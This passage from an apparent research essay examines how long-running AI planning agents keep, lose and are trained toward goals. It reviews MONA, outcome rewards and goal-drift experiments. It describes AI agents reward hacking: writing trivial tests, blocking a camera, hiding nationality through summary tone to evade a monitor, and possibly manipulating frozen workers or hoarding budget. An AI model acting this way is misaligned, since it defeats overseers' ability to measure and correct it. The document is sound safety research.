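Anthropic's research tool is closer to a re-planner. A lead agent chooses an approach, assigns parts of the question to subagents that search for information, and adapts as findings arrive. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) explains that the lead agent saves its plan to memory at the start because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The goal is therefore kept mainly in the lead agent's context, with a copy in memory. According to a passage from Anthropic quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, early versions created 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for nonexistent sources. Anthropic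 dealt with these problems mostly by rewriting prompts.

### How Cursor arrived at planners and workers

Cursor, which makes programming tools, had hundreds of agents write a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) reports that they worked for close to a week and produced more than a million lines of code. Lin's fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains that the design they used came after several failures.

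He began with a single agent that wrote a plan and received repeated prompts to keep going. It lost track of what it was doing and announced success far too early. Next he tried a team of agents with equal roles, which used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. To prevent clashes, only one agent could edit the file at a time, so twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three as they waited their turn. The agents also picked small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the hard parts.

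Lin then separated the roles. A planner set out the whole approach, an executor assigned the work, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This helped, but because all the planning was done in advance, agents that started in a bad direction could not change course until the next round. So he removed the planner and let the executor plan as it went, without having to write the plan down. This agent adapted quickly but began to sleep at random, refuse to plan more than a few narrow tasks, and declare the job finished when it wasn't. Lin thinks it had too many roles. His experience fits the argument for a re-planner quite well, since the fixed plan was too rigid and the team without a leader drifted.

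In the final design, a root planner is responsible for everything in the user's instructions and writes no code. It can hand part of the job to a subplanner, which can divide its part again. A worker takes one task, has no information about the wider system, and submits a single note when it finishes, covering what it did and any concerns, surprises or departures from the task. The planner that requested the task reads the note and can then revise its plan, even if it had treated its part as done.

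The goal persists in written notes and in the root planner's context, which the planner summarises when it gets too long. Lin told agents to rewrite their notes often instead of adding to them. Nobody intervened during the week-long run, but people changed the instructions between runs.

Cursor revised the design again in July 2026 and describes the new version as a tree with the goal at its root. Planners divide the goal into tasks for workers. The strongest models plan and cheaper ones carry out the tasks, so the models with the most influence over the project are also the most capable.

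The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* compares the old and new systems on rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. In the old system, two planners could unknowingly build the same idea in different places, and one run produced three separate packages for the same database language. In the new system, agents recorded decisions in shared design documents, and an automatic check tied the code to them. Agents also kept a short guide to surprising findings, which every new agent received at the start. Conflicting edits fell from more than 70,000 to fewer than 1,000 in one comparison, but Cursor had also built new software for merging the agents' work, so the shared documents can account for only part of the drop.

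### A scientific project

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) gives an example closer to research. Mishra-Sharma, who works at Anthropic, wanted a new version of a program that predicts the properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Its results had to agree with those of an established program, CLASS, to within 0.1 percent.

This goal was kept in several places. Mishra-Sharma and Claude wrote it into an instruction file, which Claude could edit as it worked. A separate log recorded progress and failed approaches so that later sessions would not repeat the failures. The scaffold could also hold the goal. Mishra-Sharma recommends a loop that, each time Claude says it has finished, asks whether it really has. His sample command repeats the 0.1 percent target and allows up to 20 rounds. He also followed the changes on his phone and could step in at any time.

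After a few days, the program agreed with CLASS to within one percent across its outputs, though not in every regime. For a while Claude tested the program at only one setting, and spent hours on errors a cosmologist would have spotted at once. Mishra-Sharma says long autonomous science projects currently depend on the agent having a way to tell whether it is making progress. CLASS provided the right answers throughout this project, but few research projects start with a program that can do that.

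### Long projects from short sessions

In Anthropic's coding harness, the lasting goal is kept in a written record that passes from one session to the next. No session lasts long enough to build the whole program, and the agent working in it doesn't need to care whether the program is ever finished. The agent reads the goal and the list of unfinished work, completes a piece, and updates the record for the next session. Anthropic's agents built a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run, over roughly 2,000 such sessions, more than three times the number of tasks in the twelve-week project. Limiting every session to an hour would not stop the system from steering towards a finished compiler, as long as the record survived and something kept starting new sessions.

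Engineers now deliberately build systems that keep a record of the work and start new sessions from it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores a log of everything an agent has done outside both the model and the program that calls it. If that program crashes, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (2026) covers ordinary software that does similar work for tasks lasting days or weeks. It warns that a task can survive every failure and still go wrong, for instance because the world changed while the agent was waiting. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely and decide for themselves when to act. In systems like these, a project continues after any one session ends, so stopping it requires changing the record or preventing the scaffold from starting another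 session.

In one run of Lin's browser project, the agents reorganised the code into many separate packages and left it badly broken, but over the next few days they worked their way back towards a functioning program. This is a small example of steering around obstacles, the behaviour that Soares calls "wanting". The system also took its target from text that people could change. When agents used outside libraries for code they should have written themselves, Lin listed the forbidden libraries in the instructions for a later run, which fixed the problem. But he made the change between runs, so it provides little evidence about how a planner would react to a new goal partway through one.

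Developers adopted short sessions to cope with the models' limitations, so the practice may not last. When Anthropic moved its application builder to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, it stopped dividing the work into rounds, and the coding agent ran coherently for more than two hours. As models improve, more of a project's goal may move from files back into a long-running context.

### Deciding what to pass on

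A project can continue from files only if they contain what later sessions need. This is difficult because, as Anthropic explains in a summary of its work on memory, Claude has to choose what to remember before it knows what will come next.

Suppose that on day 10 of the battery project, a worker mentions that cells from one supplier swelled slightly. The swelling seems unrelated to additives, but on day 45 it would explain why two sets of results disagree. If each evening's summary has a 95 percent chance of keeping the remark, it has about a 17 percent chance of surviving all 35 summaries.

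Keeping a complete log avoids this loss. *Scaling Managed Agents* recommends one because it is hard to know which details later steps will need, and discarding the wrong ones may be irreversible. But the session on day 45 still needs some clue that the answer is in the entries from the second week. It can't read the whole log, because recall gets worse as the context fills.

Old notes can also mislead. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports an experiment in which the facts changed after an agent recorded them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. The test was severe because the facts reversed completely, but research projects do sometimes find that an early assumption was backwards.

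Better records help somewhat. *StateHarness* (Zhang, 2026) had coding agents record their current problem, hypothesis, findings, decisions and unfinished work. When signs of trouble built up, a separate session searched the history for evidence the agent had overlooked. On one set of tasks, the share of bugs fixed rose from 35.1 to 39.5 percent and the number of loose ends fell from 60 to 43, but the agents also broke more features that had previously worked.

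All this supports an objection to relying on a series of sessions that don't remember earlier ones. A software project can often start with a list of features that stays useful to the end, but in research, whoever writes the notes in week two may need to anticipate ideas that nobody has had yet. Even finding out whether a project could be handed from one session to the next may require the deep understanding that the handoffs were meant to make unnecessary.

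The objection gives good reason to doubt that such a chain can do original research, but little reason to think that short sessions are safe. The project will fail without good handovers, and those require the model to think carefully in each session about what the project will need weeks later. A ten-minute session can therefore involve planning twelve weeks ahead. How developers trained the model determines whether it also has a reason to care about outcomes that far ahead.

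### Reading the goal and changing it

The place where a goal persists affects how easily people can find it and change it.

| Where the goal persists | Example | How to read it | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A tendency to stop work early | Test the model's behaviour or study its internal activity | Retrain or replace the model |
| Running context | The root planner's view of the browser project | Read the log of the session | Send a new instruction or start a fresh session |
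| Plan record | The feature list in Anthropic's harness | Open the file | Edit the file |
| Scaffold code | A loop that repeats an accuracy target | Read the program | Edit the program |
| A person | Mishra-Sharma's idea of a good solver | Ask | Persuade, instruct or replace the person |

Text is by far the easiest to work with, but changing a goal can take more than one edit. By decision 30 of the battery project, the original goal may also have shaped the instructions to subplanners, the design documents and hundreds of progress notes. Changing only the top line leaves all of these in place. *Decomposing Agency* suggests that a written goal can include directions for replacing it, such as when to consult a person. The plan would then include, from the start, the instruction to switch from battery life to faster charging.

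Models can often edit the text too. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create, change and delete its own memory files, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* advises developers to let Claude preserve its own context. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises the agents' memories. Customers can let it make changes automatically or review them first. A reviewer may notice a new goal line but will have more trouble noticing that a summary omits an inconvenient result. Osmani adds that a goal can lose detail each time a model summarises it, even if nobody means to change it. With a protected copy of the original goal and a complete log, reviewers could check the summaries.

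The text also omits a lot, and the weights help determine how a model fills the gaps. Lin's first instructions told agents to implement the browser's specifications, and they spent their time on features that hardly anyone uses. He had assumed that the browser should also be reasonably fast, but that part of the goal existed only in his head, and the agents did not treat speed as a goal until he said so.

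A tendency in the weights is harder to change than a written goal, which can be deleted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it detected that its context was nearly full. Anthropic worked around this by starting fresh sessions, and found the behaviour gone after switching to Claude Opus 4.5. This tendency was easy to notice because the work stopped. But a slight preference for one kind of research direction, shared by every session, might never appear in the plan record.

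*Decomposing Agency* argues, much as Christiano did, that a planner need not have such preferences, since people can work out how a burglar would break into their house without wanting to burgle it. But it also says that developers may struggle to build a strong general planner without accidentally giving it some goals of its own, and that some might give it goals on purpose.

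## What does training teach a re-planner to aim at?

Whether developers give a re-planner goals by accident depends a lot on when they reward it in training and for what. They can wait until a project ends and reward every decision according to the result. They can ask an overseer each evening to rate how useful that day's plan looks, and use the rating as the reward. Or they can skip rewards and train the model to copy human-written plans.

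### Rewarding the whole project

An *outcome reward* is a training signal that depends on how things turned out. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the way of acting with the highest expected return. The return from decision i onwards is

r_i + γ × r_(i+1) + γ² × r_(i+2) + …

where r is the reward at each decision and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. "Expected" means averaged over all the ways the project might go. Suppose the battery project pays a reward of 1 for a better battery at decision 60 and nothing before that. The first decision then gets credit for γ^59 of the reward, which is about 0.55 if γ is 0.99 but only 0.002 if γ is 0.9. If γ is 1, the first decision gets as much credit as the last.

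AgentFlow, a system from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, spreads credit in the simplest possible way. Every decision in a run receives the same reward, which is 1 if a judge model finds the final answer correct and 0 if not. The system attempts each question eight times and compares the attempts:

advantage = (this run's reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

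If two of the eight runs succeed, every decision in a successful run scores about +1.73 and every decision in a failed run about −0.58. Training makes decisions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

In any single run, much of this credit goes to decisions that made no difference. Over many runs, those decisions turn up equally often in successes and failures, so their scores cancel out. But if hoarding budget in week one raises a project's chance of success from 50 to 55 percent, hoarding will turn up slightly more often in successes. Training will then slowly reinforce it, even if neither people nor the model has identified it as helpful.

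Li and colleagues describe their method as turning one long problem into a series of single-turn updates. Each update concerns one decision, but the reward for that decision still comes from the end of the run, so the method is close to the opposite of myopic training.

### Training the planner and freezing the workers

AgentFlow has a planner that chooses the next subgoal and tool, an executor that runs the tool, a verifier that checks whether the system has enough information to answer, and a generator that writes the answer. All four used the same small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but Li and colleagues trained only the planner. With an untrained planner, the system averaged 38.5 percent on six benchmarks. Replacing the planner with the much larger GPT-4o added 5.8 points, while training the small planner on outcomes added 17.2. After training, Google searches on medical questions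 fell from 66.2 to 10.9 percent of the planner's tool calls, and use of a specialised Wikipedia search rose from zero to 59.8 percent.

The Chinese company Moonshot trained a much bigger system in the same way. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an "agent swarm" in which an orchestrator creates subagents and gives them tasks to do in parallel. Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning and froze the subagents, which were earlier snapshots of the model. The orchestrator's reward was

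λ₁ × (reward for creating subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

Moonshot rewarded creating subagents because orchestrators tended to fall back on doing all the work alone. That reward by itself invites *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. An orchestrator could start many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, so Moonshot also rewarded finished subtasks. It then gradually reduced the weights on these two rewards, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the final result.

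K2.5 scored 78.4 percent with the swarm on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, and 60.6 percent with a single agent. This comparison does not isolate the effect of training the orchestrator, since the swarm also had many more agents. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the swarm could include up to 100 subagents taking 1,500 coordinated steps, and Moonshot later reported 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for K2.6. K2.5 was the only industrial system in the survey whose maker had publicly said it trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, so it is hard to know how common the practice is at other companies.

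Moonshot froze the subagents because a final answer can be correct when some of them did badly, or wrong when some did well. Training everything at once would have made it unclear which component was responsible for the result and made learning less stable. With the subagents frozen, their work becomes part of the orchestrator's environment, like the results of a web search.

This puts all the long-horizon credit in one component. If success in week twelve depends on a request the planner made in week two, training can record that lesson only in the planner's weights, because no other weights change. The workers keep whatever habits they already had and gain no new ones. That is reassuring about the workers but less so about the re-planner, which writes the plan, hands out the tasks, and now holds everything the system has learned about getting distant results.

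More recent systems assign credit more precisely. *E³-Orch* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) trains an orchestrator that sets one milestone at a time, plans the work for it, and uses the results to choose the next. To judge a decision, the method goes back to that point, tries an alternative, and reruns everything after it. The reward for a decision is the estimated probability that it leads to success more often than a decision that failed on every try. With four reruns, a decision scores 0.50 if none succeeds, 0.78 if one does, 0.92 if two do, and over 0.99 if all four do. The orchestrator also earns rewards for low cost and for plans the workers can carry out. It beat the strongest competing systems by 0.7 to 3.8 points on seven benchmarks. But if hoarding budget helped a project succeed, this method would also detect that in far fewer runs than AgentFlow's.

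*Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains orchestrators with extra feedback from their workers. A worker that runs into trouble can pause and ask the orchestrator to change its task, tools or budget. A model then judges whether the orchestrator's original assignment caused the trouble. If it did, the model writes advice, and training moves the orchestrator towards the decision it would have made with that advice. Trouble caused by a change in the user's request doesn't count against the orchestrator. Small orchestrators trained this way succeeded about 10 percent more often than those trained by other methods, so the method may help a weaker model fill the role. The feedback arrives before the project ends, but it still depends on what happened after the decision, and the method also uses the final reward.

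Developers can split a job into short sessions and still base the reward on how the whole job turns out. *QwenGyre* (2026) is a framework for training on runs so long that software repeatedly compresses the history and passes parts of the work to sub-agents. This splits one run into several separate stretches of text, but the reward still depends on how well the whole task went. Developers could do the same with a re-planner that starts afresh every evening, rewarding all sixty of its calls based on the battery's performance in week twelve.

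Nobody in these studies trained a planner on tasks as long as a twelve-week research project. On GAIA, a test of multi-step assistant tasks, AgentFlow took an average of 5.4 turns, with a limit of ten. Each of its training batches had 32 questions with eight attempts at each, so training the same way on projects like the battery project would take 256 twelve-week attempts per batch. Developers are therefore more likely to train re-planners on shorter tasks with answers they can check, and then rely on the skills carrying over to research. These experiments don't show whether a tendency to hoard would carry over too.

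### Rewarding a step before anyone knows the result

An *approval reward* is a training signal based on an overseer's forecast of how useful a step will be, given before the outcome is known. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines this reward with myopic training. Short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, MONA was developed mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind.

Purely myopic training is the same as setting γ to 0. MONA adds an approval term:

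choose the action that maximises (immediate reward) + (approval)

The approval term is the overseer's estimate of how much a step improves the project's prospects, so an agent can learn to take steps that help only weeks later. But the overseer must be able to see in advance why they would help, because a step's reward must not depend on anything that happens after it.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are needed to earn an undeserved reward and neither is enough alone. Consider an agent that writes tests for a program and then writes the program, like a student who sets an exam and then sits it. Suppose the rewards are as follows:

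| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests now | Reward for the program later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because their total reward is higher, at 1.8 against 1.5. Myopic training favours the careful tests because it counts only the immediate reward, which is 0.9 for careful tests and 0.8 for easy ones. Mild discounting would not fix ordinary training, which favours the easy tests whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.25. The myopic agent still tries to write a good program at the second step, but it has no reason to choose easy tests at the first step to increase its later reward.

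Farquhar and colleagues make the general point in their Theorem 3.1, using a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action. In ordinary training, an action at step i affects the state s_i, which affects s_(i+1), and so on to the end, with a reward at each stage. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward from step i onwards. With MONA, it has an incentive to control only the state s_i, the immediate reward and the approval.

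In the battery project, training with MONA gives the re-planner a reason to make tonight's plan look good to the overseer, and perhaps to mislead them about it. But it gives the re-planner no reason to make next week's overseer more lenient, or to hoard budget for week nine unless the overseer thinks that would be wise. The theorem concerns what the training objective rewards and does not show what a trained model will want.

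### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In the test-writing experiment, a real version of the example above, Farquhar and colleagues had Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten tests for a simple programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much they covered. The program's reward depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for long code. Because the model was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act like a bad programmer at the start, to leave it something to learn. They trained it ten times with each method.

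After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote programs that always returned the same fixed value. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. Both agents had tried cheating during training, and both had received the same scores for each step. The only difference was that the ordinary agent's reward for the program also counted towards its choice of tests.

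This matters because developers sometimes score an orchestrator's decisions one by one. Feng and colleagues mention an earlier method in which a language model grades each decision against a rubric. Such grades do not prevent multi-step hacking if the final reward still counts towards earlier decisions, even though they look like approval.

The camera experiment allowed longer plans. An agent on a four-by-four grid earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The designers wanted it to push in only one box, and a camera ended the attempt as soon as it detected a box going in. The agent could earn nearly twice as much by first pushing a box in front of the camera and then getting both boxes into the hole.

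The researchers based the approval reward on how valuable each move would be to an agent that did the job properly. They then varied the trained agent's horizon, the number of steps ahead it optimised. With accurate approval, the agent never learned to block the camera at a horizon of one step, but blocking became more common as the horizon grew. When random errors were added to the approval, the one-step agent failed more often, and good performance required a somewhat longer horizon. Even with large errors, at least one horizon gave good performance without cheating. Longer horizons were also safe if blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, but developers of a real system would not know how many steps its most likely hack requires.

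The researchers also trained a small neural network on the task. In the data they released, the network cheated in 91.5 percent of attempts after ordinary training. After training with MONA, it cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. MONA could also stop an agent that always cheated at the start from cheating, in about as many steps as training a new agent from scratch.

In another experiment, the agent summarised a loan application and then decided from its own summary whether to grant the loan. The researchers made the applicant's nationality perfectly predict the rewarded answer, but the agent was not supposed to use it, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. The ordinary agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which the monitor did not catch. The MONA agent did not learn to do this, and its score was close to the best possible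 without knowing the nationality.

### When a frozen model supplies the approval

Asking an overseer to predict the value of every step is slow. A faster alternative is to let a model continue from that step and observe the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan task. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision became the summary's approval reward. The agent still trained on one step at a time and never received credit for its own later decision.

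The hack came back because the agent learned to make its summaries sound more positive or negative depending on nationality, and the frozen model responded to the tone. Changing only the nationality on an application now changed the decision, as it did with ordinary training. Myopic training had removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its later self, but the agent still had an incentive to influence the frozen model because the reward now depended on what that model did.

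A planner trained on outcomes with frozen workers is in much the same position. It writes an assignment, a worker that isn't being trained carries it out, and the planner is rewarded for the result. Suppose that workers take more shortcuts when an assignment stresses the deadline, and that shortcuts tend to raise the final score. Training would then favour planners that stress deadlines. Each assignment would look reasonable to a reader, and neither the planner nor the worker would need to plan to cheat. This is an inference from one small experiment, but it assumes only that a frozen model reacts predictably to wording, as language models generally do.

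Engineers often want this kind of influence. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes QAgent, a search agent that earns a reward of 1 if a frozen model answers correctly from the documents the agent found, and 0 otherwise. The survey treats learning from a frozen model's success as a general principle for training helpers, because it teaches them to supply what the model can use. Whether that is help or manipulation depends on how well the final score captures what people want. It does so fairly well for factual questions, but in a research project a striking result may score well even if it is false.

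Freezing the workers limits what a planner can learn. Farquhar and colleagues examined how the ordinary loan agent had learned to cheat and found that it began with summaries whose tone would sway any copy of the original model. It later found a better method that worked well only when the agent itself read the summary, as if the two steps shared a code. A frozen worker cannot learn a new code, so a planner can influence it only in ways it already responds to. But a re-planner also writes to itself. In AgentFlow, Kimi K2.5 and E³-Orch, the same trained model makes both early and late decisions in a run, and all of these decisions receive credit for the result. The planner could therefore learn both kinds of hacking, by wording assignments to suit the workers and by leaving notes that its later calls will read in a particular way.

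Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest but most restrictive is for overseers to predict how they would finish the task themselves, and to approve steps that would help them do so. The researchers expect that it will often be better for overseers to judge how useful a step would be if the agent carried on from there. Overseers could also ask a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market. But traders in a loan market might notice the coded nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and so raise the approval without anyone telling the overseer why. Approval depends even more on outcomes if it comes from running the project in a simulator, and running the project for real and rewarding the result is ordinary training.

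### What approval costs

The obvious drawback of training on approval is that an overseer will not approve of good ideas that look bad. In 2016, experts first took the program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol for a mistake, and later considered it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that learning such a move with MONA would have been difficult, perhaps impossible. In Go, a strange winning move is safe to reward because the rules define winning exactly. In research, a strange plan with an impressive result might be a discovery, or it might have exploited a fault in how people measure success. An approval-trained re-planner would miss some discoveries and also avoid some of these exploits.

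This is a serious limitation for a re-planner, which must sometimes respond to findings that nobody expected. But the overseer doesn't need to have thought of the plan, only to recognise its value after seeing it, and the agent can explain its reasoning first. Farquhar and colleagues warn, however, that explanations also make it easier to persuade an overseer to approve a bad step. They prove that if the approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. At every decision, the agent can pick the action after which the expert would do best, even if the expert would have picked another. With perfect approval, it could find the best possible strategy. How much performance MONA gives up therefore depends largely on how accurate the overseer's forecasts are.

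Good forecasts may be hard to automate. The follow-up paper *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact approval in the camera task with approval from trained classifiers, which estimated how likely a move was to lead to proper behaviour and how likely it was to lead to cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task properly in only 11.9 percent of attempts. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiment used about a million. Since the agent mostly failed to learn the task, the absence of cheating is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would do. The result is more a warning that overseers are hard to build than evidence that imperfect ones are safe.

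MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the test-writing task, an agent could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step the largest unit they can still evaluate accurately. This is difficult with a re-planner, because a revised plan for the remaining six weeks can be a single step. If the plan is long enough to hide a scheme from the overseer, the agent can benefit from the scheme within that one step.

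A short horizon does not guarantee that an agent won't hack, even with small steps. The agent may happen on the first half of a hack because that half earns approval for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues also construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets a return of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead gets −91, so a longer horizon does not always improve performance.

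The researchers who proposed MONA meant it for systems whose misbehaviour people can no longer detect reliably. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, because they thought developers could keep those in check by watching for reward hacking and correcting it.

### Goals that the reward did not require

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned the value of myopic training in a 2020 post, *Arguments against myopic training*. Farquhar and colleagues cite him and agree that a model could learn to pursue its own goals even if its training rewards only immediate approval. MONA removes one incentive for multi-step hacking, but a model with a settled character might still hack for reasons that did not come from its reinforcement learning.

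The approval term makes this worry more pressing for a re-planner. To earn approval each evening, it must propose steps that will help the battery twelve weeks later. One model might do this by predicting what the overseer will like, while another might care about the battery and work out what would improve it. As long as the overseer also wants a better battery and judges well, both models earn the same approval, so training does not directly favor either. A change of goal, like the one at decision 30, could reveal the difference.

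Nobody yet knows which of these models training tends to produce. Caring about a fixed target might be simpler than modelling a person's opinions, and so easier to learn. But a model that secretly kept its own target would lose approval whenever its advice differed from what the overseer wanted, so training with many different goals and overseers should weaken that tendency. Farquhar and colleagues' success in retraining the camera-blocking agent supports this a little, but that agent was a small network in a simple grid. It also practised in exactly the situation where it had cheated, which may not be possible with a re-planner that would defend its goal only in rare circumstances.

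A mistake in the loan experiment suggests how much earlier training matters. In one set of runs, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent earned more by mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still avoided mentioning it and conveyed it through tone instead. The researchers think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality, which shaped what it tried. That habit was polite, but less welcome habits may last just as well when developers give a final stage of approval training to a model that has already learned from outcome rewards.

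### Copying human plans

A developer can avoid rewards altogether by training a model on records of how people ran their projects. At each point in the record, training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the next piece of text that the human planner wrote. If a plan contains the words w₁ to w_n, the model minimises

−[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(w_n | everything before it)]

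This objective covers only the next word and doesn't include the project's success. But people write today's instruction with week twelve in mind, so a model that predicts their instructions well must produce ones that make sense for week twelve. Farquhar and colleagues similarly observe that language models learn to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs.

Training with a short horizon can still produce a system that makes long-range plans. This point came up in the debate under a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who doubted that AI would have much of an advantage over people in long-term planning. How far ahead a planner looks therefore matters less than whether training ever rewarded it for reaching the distant result. A model that imitates human project leaders well would hoard budget in week one about as often as they do, and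 only because they do. If they defend a favourite project when funders try to change it, the model may copy that too.

The main drawback of imitation is poor performance when something goes wrong. Li and colleagues also tried training AgentFlow's planner to imitate GPT-4o's decisions. Average accuracy fell by 19 points, to about half that of the untrained planner. On a number puzzle called the Game of 24, it dropped from 31 to 7 percent. They attribute the drop to a training objective that rewards matching words instead of solving the problem, which left the planner unable to adapt to tool results or recover from early mistakes. GPT-4o itself did well in the same role, so its decisions were not the problem. This was a small model copying a larger one, and a stronger model that learned from people might do much better.

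Small departures from the human examples can add up over a long project. If an imitator has a 98 percent chance at each decision of staying in the kind of situation its examples cover, its chance of doing so through sixty decisions is about 30 percent. Records of people recovering from their own mistakes would help, but few complete records exist of how research leaders changed their minds, and published papers tend to leave those changes out.

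Developers can improve an imitator by training it on the plans that worked. Moonshot used a version of this for visual tasks, training on the model's successful attempts. In one step of Feng and colleagues' method, the orchestrator learns to copy its own past decisions, with more weight given to runs that ended well. But if hoarding budget makes a project slightly more likely to succeed, hoarding will be slightly more common among the successful plans than among all plans, and a model that copies only the successful ones will hoard more than the people who wrote the plans.

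## How do long-running planning agents treat their goals in practice?

However developers train it, a re-planner can lose its goal, which makes it bad at its job, or keep pursuing the old goal after the people in charge have changed it, which makes it dangerous. Designers hoped that short horizons would prevent the second failure. In experiments from 2025, models mostly lost their goals. Newer models keep their goals much better, but OpenAI's tests from 2026 show that a model with the right goal can still overstep its authority to reach it.

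### Losing the goal under pressure

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage simulated share portfolios, one trading quarter at a time. The prompt told each model either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, and no share served both goals. News stories and emails then argued for the other goal, without ever instructing the model to switch. The score was

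drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal in an undisturbed run − the same share under pressure

An agent that invests 80 percent of its budget correctly when left alone and 60 percent under pressure scores 0.2. The researchers ran each version 20 times.

When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37, and agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. The stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted further from profit than the weaker ones. Drift fell sharply when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". The messages that were best at causing drift appealed to the model's trained tendency to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example by describing the needs of pension funds. An agent that drifted may therefore have given way to people with a reasonable complaint rather than forgotten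 its goal. A correctable re-planner should also give way to such people if they have the authority to redirect it.

In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions later, and then to return to cutting emissions. Research projects often need this kind of detour. The battery project might spend three weeks building a test rig, and a poor re-planner would keep improving the rig afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a detour of only 16 quarters. Across 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in what it bought, even after a detour of 64 quarters, which took over 90,000 tokens. Agents were generally worse at selling the old shares than at choosing new ones. A re-planner with the same weakness would order the right new experiments but fail to cancel the old ones.

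To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the record of the detour with a single token repeated to the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with meaningless sentences, performance got worse as the number of such replies grew. This suggests that agents drift largely because they imitate what the record shows them doing, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

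### Drift that comes with the record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with a more explicit prompt and newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over 30 quarters of pressure, all the newer models drifted very little or not at all. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

The newer models did much worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and usually went further. Models that reasoned in writing before acting resisted better, but some of them identified the correct goal and still failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When the inherited record included a 32-quarter detour, only GPT-5.1 reliably recovered.

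In a project that runs as a series of short sessions, a strong re-planner that keeps to its goal when working alone could still follow a weaker predecessor away from that goal. The experiment may overstate this risk because the new model received the old one's full transcript. A progress note instead would give it fewer bad decisions to imitate, but also fewer clues that something had gone wrong.

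The effect also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Critical patients had a 20 percent chance of dying at each step they waited. Most of the newer models kept to the rule under this pressure, and most recovered after taking over a drifting agent's record. Menon and colleagues think the simpler choices may have made recovery easier.

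The emergency room example also shows that low drift isn't always desirable. An agent scored well by ranking patients by insurance while the sickest died. Many hospitals would prefer an agent that stopped to ask whether the rule was a mistake, but the drift score doesn't distinguish that from losing track of a good goal.

### Editing the goal halfway through

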